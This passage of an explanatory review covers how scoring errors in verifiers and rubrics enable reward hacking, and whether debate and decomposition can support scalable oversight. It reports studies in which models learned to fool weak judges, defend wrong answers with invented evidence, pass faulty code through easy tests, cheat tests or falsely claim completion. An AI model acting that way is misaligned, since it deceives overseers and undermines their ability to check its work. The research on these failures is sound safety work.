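One possible explanation is that the errors have heavy tails, meaning that very large errors are much more common than under a bell curve. Suppose the verifier with a correlation of 0.58 also has a fault that gives one answer in a thousand the highest possible score, whatever its quality. The fault rarely matters when the verifier chooses from 16 answers, and the winner's quality is still about 1.0 standard deviations above average. This rises to 1.3 with 100 answers but falls to 0.7 with 1,000, because the winner is usually an answer with a faulty score. With 5,000 answers, it is close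 to zero. A test on a few hundred answers could easily miss the fault.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) works out how different kinds of scoring error affect the quality of the top-scoring answer. With bell-curve errors, quality keeps rising as the number of answers grows. With somewhat heavier tails, it levels off, and with very heavy tails it eventually returns to the average. If the errors are largest for poor answers, even bell-curve errors can make the top-scoring answer worse than one picked at random, because poor answers then get the most extreme scores.

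Gui and colleagues rarely found such failures when they tested reward models on public collections of answers, and all of the failures involved coding. The researchers also caused one by showing a reward model the answers to maths problems without the questions. Accuracy peaked when the model chose from four answers, and was six points lower when it chose from 256. A developer who checks a reward model only on ordinary pairs of answers can miss this kind of failure, because when a model chooses from 64 answers, about half of the winners come from the top 1% of scores.

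Heavy tails can be more dangerous in training than in selection. Developers often penalise a model for drifting too far from its original behaviour. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that this penalty doesn't solve the problem, because a model can earn a huge reward by producing a few wildly overrated answers slightly more often. Best-of-n selection limits this effect because it can make any answer at most n times as likely as before. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that best-of-n selection avoids the most severe failures when the tails are only moderately heavy.

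### How a rubric becomes a reward

Rubric scores usually have a fixed range, so they can't contain wildly large values, but a trick that always earns full marks can do similar damage. The usual formula combines an AI judge's decisions on the separate criteria:

reward = (Σ wₖgₖ for desirable criteria + Σ |wₖ|(1 − gₖ) for undesirable criteria) / Σ |wₖ| for all criteria

Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and gₖ is 1 if the judge decides it holds and 0 if not. In a rubric for a question about a child's fever, for example, saying when to see a doctor might have a weight of 5, giving the maximum dose of a medicine 3, and recommending unnecessary antibiotics −2. An answer that says when to see a doctor, leaves out the dose and doesn't mention antibiotics earns (5 + 0 + 2)/10, or 0.7. If the judge wrongly decides the answer gives the dose, it earns 1.

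Rubric rewards have had some success. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a judge using checklists was less accurate than specialised reward models on a standard test but trained better models. They also report that models scored higher on OpenAI's HealthBench test when the rubrics were written with the help of reference answers (35.9 against 32.0).

### Training with a weak and a strong verifier

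Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much the verifier's quality matters. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on medical and science questions, once with a weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) in each domain. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which was not used in training, checked the results.

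Before training, they compared the verifiers' decisions with the panel's majority vote.

| Verifier | Subject | Agreed with the panel | Wrongly credited a criterion | Wrongly denied a criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| Weak | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Strong | Medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Strong | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

Mahmoud and colleagues call the last two columns false-positive and false-negative rates, but each row adds up to about 100%, so these columns show shares of all judgments, not α and β. If the panel credited about 30% of the criteria, roughly what it gave the untrained model, the weak verifier's α in medicine would be 10.3/70, or 0.15, and its β 6.8/30, or 0.23. The factor would then be about 0.63 in medicine and, by the same method, 0.57 in science. If the errors were random, both models should have kept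 improving, but more slowly.

The weak verifier's reward kept rising while the panel's reward levelled off. Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the verifier had newly credited since the last check and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected.

| Training verifier | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
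| Strong | 15–21%, with no upward trend | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

Part of the rise under the weak verifier could have happened without the model learning a trick. A noisy verifier will credit some criteria by chance at every check, and once the model stops making real progress, those chance credits become a larger share of the new ones. But that would not explain why the model later got worse on HealthBench, an outside test. Its score rose from 0.214 before training to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain. That was still better than before training, but the strong verifier raised the score by almost half, to 0.316.

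The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the types of mistake were similar. In about 36% of cases, the verifier credited a multi-part criterion when the answer met only some of the parts. In about 35%, it gave credit for something the answer only implied, and in the rest, it accepted something on the right topic that wasn't what the criterion required. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical experiment with larger models and the weak verifier, the share of wrongly credited criteria rose by a similar amount.

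Each combination was trained only once, so chance may have affected the size of the differences. The panel consisted of AI models, which may share some of the verifiers' mistakes. Its members agreed fairly well with human experts on a separate set of answers, as did the strong verifier.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to tell, without consulting a panel, when to stop training. They had the model write answers while it could see the rubric, then measured how much less likely the model would be to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap stopped closing around the time the panel's reward stopped rising, whereas the weak verifier's own reward did not indicate when this happened.

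### An accurate verifier and an incomplete rubric

A better verifier can't correct for what the rubric leaves out. After a model had medical training with the strong verifier, the three panel models preferred its answers to the untrained model's on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric. Without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%.

The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points, but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. It also made the average answer almost three times as long. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a safety warning, and only about 9% depended on avoiding errors or other unwanted content. Adding material was therefore usually a good way to earn more reward, even if some of it was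 wrong.

The panel's preference partly reflects the criteria it was given. The instructions for judging without the rubric asked the models to consider conciseness and relevance, which both count against long answers, and to pay special attention to factual errors. Doctors or patients might have weighed these qualities differently. The result was also closer on HealthBench questions, where the panel's majority preferred the untrained model on 57% of those with a clear winner. But the lower factual accuracy is hard to dismiss as a matter of taste.

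A stronger verifier still helped. In medicine, overall quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak verifier and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

### Using programs for the criteria they can check

Many open-ended tasks have parts that a program can check. A report on a chart, for example, might need a correct total and a sensible explanation. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) handle each criterion separately. For the total, a language model finds the figure in the report and a program compares it with the correct one. The language model isn't shown the correct figure, so it can't mistakenly copy that instead of the report's figure. An AI judge assesses the explanation. If the report fails an essential criterion, it gets no reward, so extra detail can't make up for a wrong total.

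On 15 tests, most of which combined images and text, this method scored an average of 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than ordinary RLVR, depending on the training data, and up to 4.7 points higher than the untrained model. Yu and colleagues chose the best version of each trained model by its scores on these same tests, which probably exaggerates the gain over the untrained model more than the gain over RLVR.

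Other developers have combined programs and judges in different ways. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, have a language model compare two answers using criteria written for that pair, while programs check things like length and format. Models trained this way did better than those trained with an ordinary reward model. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, trained a small model to rewrite search queries. They turned experts' comments on about 100 examples into a rubric and combined its score with a computed measure of whether the search found the answer. This improved search results by up to 6.7% compared with pass-or-fail rewards.

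Part of the benefit came from having more possible scores. The model wrote eight versions of each query, and if all eight earned the same reward, training did not favor any of them. A pass-or-fail reward gave different scores within only 6.5% of these groups, while the combined reward did so in 44%. The extra detail helps only if it reflects real differences in quality, so Bansal and colleagues first checked the rubric's scores against the experts' grades.

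Programs used as verifiers can also accept wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of a widely used set of coding tasks. For 28.5% of the tasks sampled, an AI attacker found a wrong solution that passed the tests.

A developer who can't use a trusted verifier at every training step can still occasionally substitute it for the imperfect one. Egashira and colleagues found that using a perfect verifier on every tenth step was enough to get most of the stalled models learning again. To prevent the collapse caused by "python", they had to use it on every second step. Even then, the model kept using the word, but it learned to combine it with correct arithmetic.

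## What does expert unreliability imply for supervising AI systems?

Open-ended tasks have no perfect verifier, and the best substitute is usually a human expert. Scalable oversight methods are meant to give that expert a job that people can do well. The UK government's AI Security Institute describes this as turning hard problems into easier ones that people can judge reliably. Whether this works depends on how reliably people judge the easier problems.

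Suppose an AI system writes a long report arguing that a new model is safe to release, and nobody can reliably judge the report as a whole. Decomposition splits that judgment into smaller questions, such as whether an experiment made a fair comparison. People answer these questions, and a rule combines their answers into an overall judgment. This approach assumes that people answer the smaller questions correctly and that the rule is sound.

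Recursive reward modelling starts with tasks that people can judge unaided. A model learns to predict their judgments and then helps them evaluate harder tasks, and their new judgments train the next model. This assumes that people stay accurate at every stage when a model helps them. Otherwise, a bias in the first judgments could pass to all the later models.

In debate, one AI defends the report, another attacks it, and a person judges the point they end up disputing. This assumes that the person judges that point correctly and that the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood. Bowkis and colleagues at UK AISI object that all three methods depend on a single person giving a clear and correct answer to each small question.

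### Twenty judgments at 95%

Suppose the report's conclusion depends on 20 judgments and a person gets each one right 95% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. For someone who is right 85% of the time, the chance is 4%. To have a 95% chance of getting all 20 right, a person would need to get each one right 99.7% of the time.

Asking three people about each step and taking the majority answer would raise the reliability of a step to 99.3% and the chance of a flawless chain to 86%. But this corrects only random errors, not mistakes that all three people share.

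Debate addresses this problem with less work, because the person doesn't have to check all 20 steps. If one step is wrong, the opposing AI points to it, and the person judges only that step. The chance of a correct verdict is then 95% again.

Debate between AIs can fail when a flawed argument is so complicated that neither debater can say which step is wrong. Researchers call this the obfuscated-arguments problem, and theorists have proposed new forms of debate to deal with it.

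Debate can also fail when the AI arguing against the report is the dishonest one. Suppose a 20-step report is sound, but each step has a 5% chance of being one that people consistently misjudge. Then 64% of such reports contain at least one such step. A debater who knows which steps people misjudge can attack one and win, so the person reaches the right verdict only 36% of the time, no better than if they had checked the whole chain. If people's mistakes were random, the debater couldn't predict them and would win only 5% of the time, so debate handles random errors much better than shared bias.

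Irving, one of the inventors of debate, discusses this weakness in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025). People may be wrong about very few of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could steer them towards strange questions that they usually get wrong. Irving suggests letting the attacking AI overrule people's answers to a small share of questions. A claim then survives only if its support holds up without those answers. If every step in an argument is essential, one overruled answer could defeat the claim, so the defender would need several separate lines of support.

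The researcher Wei Dai asked in reply how anyone could measure ε without correct answers to compare people's answers with. Irving answered that larger teams with more time can sometimes supply better answers. Failing that, developers could raise ε until the system stops making progress and then lower it slightly. Irving conceded that this isn't a great option, since it sets ε by what is useful rather than what is safe.

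### Why reviewers might miss an AI system's mistakes

Bowkis and colleagues apply these worries to a plan for automating AI safety research. Under the plan, each generation of AI systems gathers evidence about the next, and this evidence yields an estimate of the probability that the next system isn't scheming (covertly pursuing a goal of its own). They argue that the estimate could be badly wrong without anyone noticing, even if the AI systems doing the research aren't sabotaging it.

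Bowkis and colleagues start from tasks that are hard to supervise. Researchers can't safely give a powerful system the chance to cause a disaster and see what it does, so they have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much the results reveal about the real system. Bowkis and colleagues think human judgment is systematically flawed on questions like this.

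The evidence from the professions supports only part of that claim. AI safety researchers comparing research proposals agreed barely more often than chance, but low agreement is a sign of noise, which averaging can reduce. Evidence of systematic error is harder to find. One example is peer reviewers' preference for positive results. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, also cites an estimate that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes when predicting defendants' misconduct. Researchers could make that estimate because they had records of what defendants did. No such records exist for future AI systems, so nobody knows how large the biases of AI safety researchers are.

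Splitting up a task leaves parts that still need judgment, such as deciding how relevant an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model is to the safety of a different model. Evidence from the professions is mixed on whether splitting helps. NIH reviewers were less consistent about a proposal's significance than about its overall merit, and NeurIPS committees agreed less about a paper's likely impact than about its quality. In the planted-error experiment, though, people agreed closely when they counted the errors in a review and less closely when they rated its quality. Splitting a task seems to help when it produces questions of fact, but it can make judgments less consistent when it isolates the vaguest part.

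Splitting can still help if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but how much easier they must be depends on the method. Suppose a researcher is right about a whole proposal 62% of the time, and splitting it produces five questions that must all be answered correctly. The researcher would have to be right about each question 91% of the time to match that accuracy. In a debate that narrows to one question, any accuracy above 62% on that question would be an improvement, as long as the debaters find the question that matters.

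Training an AI system for reviewers' approval leaves the mistakes they are least likely to catch. For example, if reviewers catch 55% of one kind of error and 5% of another, and a system makes both kinds equally often, they catch 30% overall, which is about the share of major planted errors that the BMJ's reviewers found. If training then removes the first kind completely, the system makes half as many errors, but review becomes almost worthless because reviewers catch only 5% of those that remain.

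Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems to make unfamiliar mistakes too. For example, an AI system doing research might give a test of scheming a file name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested, which a human researcher is unlikely to do. They also cite developers' own reports from spring 2026 that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. People can still catch most errors like these, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that harder tasks will produce errors people can't catch.

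Reviewers who combine evidence from several papers can underestimate risk if the papers share an assumption. Suppose a reviewer starts with even odds that a model is safe, and each of ten research papers triples the odds. If the papers are independent, the odds become 59,049 to 1. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory has a 10% chance of being false. If it is false, the papers provide no evidence and the odds are even again. The chance that the model is unsafe is then about 10% × 50%, or one in twenty, even though no paper contains a mistake.

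Experiments on judges support this step well. Nine AI judges provided about as much information as two independent ones, and in *SLMJury* (2026) the best panel of three AI judges was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge. Human researchers share assumptions too, but AI researchers that are copies of one model, with the same training, probably share more mistakes. They can also produce far more papers for someone to combine.

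### Models that learned to convince people

The third step has been the easiest to test. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models, now long out of date, to win approval for answering questions about a long passage and for writing programs. For the questions, they tried one reward based on people's general preferences between chatbots and another based on judgments of this particular task. People then had three minutes to judge whether each answer was correct and ten minutes to judge each program.

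| Task and reward | Rise in approval | People's error rate, before and after training | Wrong work that people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

The models' work hardly became more correct. With the task-specific reward, people did worse than chance. The models had learned to defend wrong answers with cherry-picked or invented evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the few simple tests people tried.

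The programming task also gives rare direct evidence of shared bias. Two people's ratings of the same programs correlated at 0.63, but one person's ratings correlated with actual correctness at only 0.49. If correctness were the only thing the ratings had in common, they would have correlated at about 0.49², or 0.24. Most of the agreement must have come from something else, probably the habit of checking programs with a few easy tests. The reward used in training, which ran only the two easiest tests, correlated with people's ratings at 0.59, more strongly than actual correctness did.

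Wen and colleagues had designed that reward to imitate people's habits, so it was bound to be easy to exploit. The general reward for question-answering is a fairer test because it came from preferences that developers actually used, and it also made wrong answers more convincing. The short time limits are a bigger concern, since careful experts with a whole afternoon might have caught many of the errors, though few developers could have experts spend that long on every answer.

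### Giving people more time and more help

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could do better with more help. Their questions covered law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, and each had two possible answers. Participants knew that the AI model was usually but not always right. It answered about 75% of the questions correctly.

In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each, then talked to the model and answered again. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, still below the model's 75%. Half of them had also read the model's arguments for both answers. This made no significant difference overall, but these people were more accurate on the questions the model got wrong.

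In the second study, 106 paid freelancers answered 48 questions each and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. Half also received research suggestions written by the AI. Those with suggestions were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without them and 73% for a separate group of ten who had no AI help. Experts thought only about 40% of the AI's suggestions were likely to be useful. After their research, people became more confident in the AI's answer, even when that answer was wrong.

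Recchia and colleagues attribute the misplaced confidence to confirmation bias, people's tendency to favour evidence for what they already believe. That is plausible, but even an honest search may have turned up misleading evidence on these questions. The group without AI help did about as well, so seeing the AI's answer doesn't seem to have lowered accuracy much, if at all. Two people in that group scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main study.

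Someone who accepted every AI answer without reading it would have scored 75%. Overall accuracy can therefore look good even when supervision has failed completely. A better measure is how often people reject wrong answers, and a test needs plenty of wrong answers to estimate this well.

An earlier, more hopeful study by Bowman and colleagues found that people working with a model did better than either the model or people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and found that, on factual questions, people who had longer conversations with the model did worse. They suspect that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise trusted the model, a strategy that helps only as long as people know things the model doesn't.

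### Do debates lead people to the truth?

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had people judge claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. They arranged for about half the participants to start with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued opposite sides in short written debates.

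Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate, a statistically significant gain, and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among people who talked to a single AI arguing for one answer. However, the debate group started ten points lower, and each group had fewer than 100 people, so the gap between their final scores could easily be due to chance. The debate group's final score was also not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two options.

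Combining the verdicts of several people who had read the debates worked better. Majority votes were right 62.5% of the time, and votes weighted by confidence 65.3%. Discussing the debate as a group did not improve accuracy (63.0% before and 62.2% after), much like the discussions among grant reviewers. Confidence was some guide to accuracy here, since verdicts given with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100 were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all verdicts.

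Persuasive presentation can undo some of this benefit. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues showed 369 people AI debates about detective stories with known culprits. Changing how one side presented its case moved verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether or not it was right. The researchers used only debates in which the change had swayed at least one AI judge, so such changes may have a smaller effect on average.

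People were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. This resembles the order effects in music and gymnastics, but it is weaker evidence than it appears. There were only four stories, and the truthful side always spoke first in the same two, which may have been easier.

### When a critic helps

AI critics have done better on code, logic and mathematics. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong AI model propose an answer, a second copy of it agree or disagree, and a weaker model judge whether the answer was correct. In three of the five pairings of strong and weak models, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, and the judge accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. The critic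 made no difference in the other two.

The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but both conditions make sense. One critique provided almost all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument brought no measurable improvement.

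A critic can also help a judge stay accurate during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on maths problems, using a weaker AI judge where Wen and colleagues had used human raters. Without a critic, the model's reward rose while its accuracy fell, because it learned to fool the judge. With a critic that received more reward when the judge rejected the answer, the judge stayed accurate for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% when a program checked the answers.

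The stability matters more than the two-point gain. On a task without an answer key, developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and stop there, so they need a method whose accuracy doesn't fall if they keep going.

The critic could fool the judge too. Without a length limit, critiques kept getting longer, and the critic won on almost every problem because the judge overrated long text. A limit of 150 words or less prevented this, but it also stopped the critic from explaining complicated errors. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to fooling the judge unless developers add restrictions like this.

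In all of these tasks, a judge could confirm the critic's point, for example by running a program on an input that makes it fail. A critic who says a research question is unimportant can offer much less evidence that a judge could check, so there is little reason yet to expect the same gains on judgments like this.

### What counts as the right answer?

These experiments used tasks with known answers so that the researchers could tell when the judges were wrong. The tasks that most need oversight have no known answers, so Bowkis and colleagues suggest two substitutes. In the first, non-experts use an oversight method on work that experts can judge, and the experts' verdicts serve as the correct answers. In the second, AI systems work on research problems that people solved too recently for the solutions to be in the systems' training data.

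When a test treats expert verdicts as the correct answers, the experts' mistakes affect its results. Random errors make real gains look smaller, as they do when developers compare verifiers. With experts who are right 62% of the time, a method that raised non-experts' accuracy by ten percentage points would appear to raise it by only 2.4.

Shared bias can again make the worse method look better. If the experts are all wrong about the same 10% of questions, a method that always leads non-experts to the truth scores 90% against the experts' answers, while one that leads them to copy the experts scores 100%.

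Testing on solved problems avoids this, provided that later events, and not just another panel's opinion, settled the question. But such problems are scarce, and each becomes useless for testing once its solution enters the training data. Problems that people have managed to solve may also be easier to judge than those that remain.

### Learning from tasks that can be checked

Another way to avoid relying on unreliable judges is to train models on checkable tasks and hope the skill carries over to open-ended work. Training on checkable tasks has greatly improved AI, and in September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. But none of the models that Epoch AI graded that November met its standard for an employee on any task.

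Bowkis and colleagues think that models' good writing is better explained by training on human feedback about writing than by skill at mathematics spreading to open-ended work. As an example of the transfer that safety research would need, they describe a developer who trains a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping that it will learn to design new experiments that reveal dishonesty. If the existing tests measure honesty poorly, the model could predict their results perfectly and learn little about honesty. Someone would also have to judge the new experiments to find out whether the skill had transferred, which brings back the original problem of unreliable judgment.

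Human expertise doesn't always transfer between similar tasks. Pathologists are very good at recognising invasive cancer but poor at recognising atypia. Skills an AI system learns on checkable tasks may not transfer either, so this kind of training is most promising where people can eventually test the result. For instance, a model that proposes drug treatments can learn from chemistry and biology problems, and researchers can test its proposals in trials.

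### Mistakes that later work can correct

Science has made great progress even though peer reviewers miss most planted errors and agree only slightly about which papers to accept. A wrong paper does limited damage if other scientists try to build on it and fail. Bowkis and colleagues accept this, but note that this kind of correction works better in physics, where hypotheses are relatively easy to test, than in psychology.

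Correction also requires that others can check the work. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that carry out research automatically. Developers had released the code for 83% of the systems, but had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run for only 38%. Developers could release these with fairly little effort.

Much of AI supervision resembles ordinary science in that people can correct errors after they notice them. If raters wrongly reward a model for flattering its users, people complain, and the developer can withdraw the model and retrain it. Unreliable judges make this correction slower and more expensive but don't prevent it.

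Under the plan to have each generation of AI vouch for the next, releasing a dangerous system by mistake might leave nobody able to withdraw it. The plan also relies on a series of assessments. If each has a 95% chance of being right, the chance of getting through 20 generations without a mistake is 36%, the same as for the 20-step report. If people could catch and reverse nine out of ten mistakes before they did lasting harm, the chance of avoiding such harm would be 90%. Reaching 90% without any correction would require each assessment to be right 99.5% of the time, a higher rate than pathologists achieve for invasive cancer.
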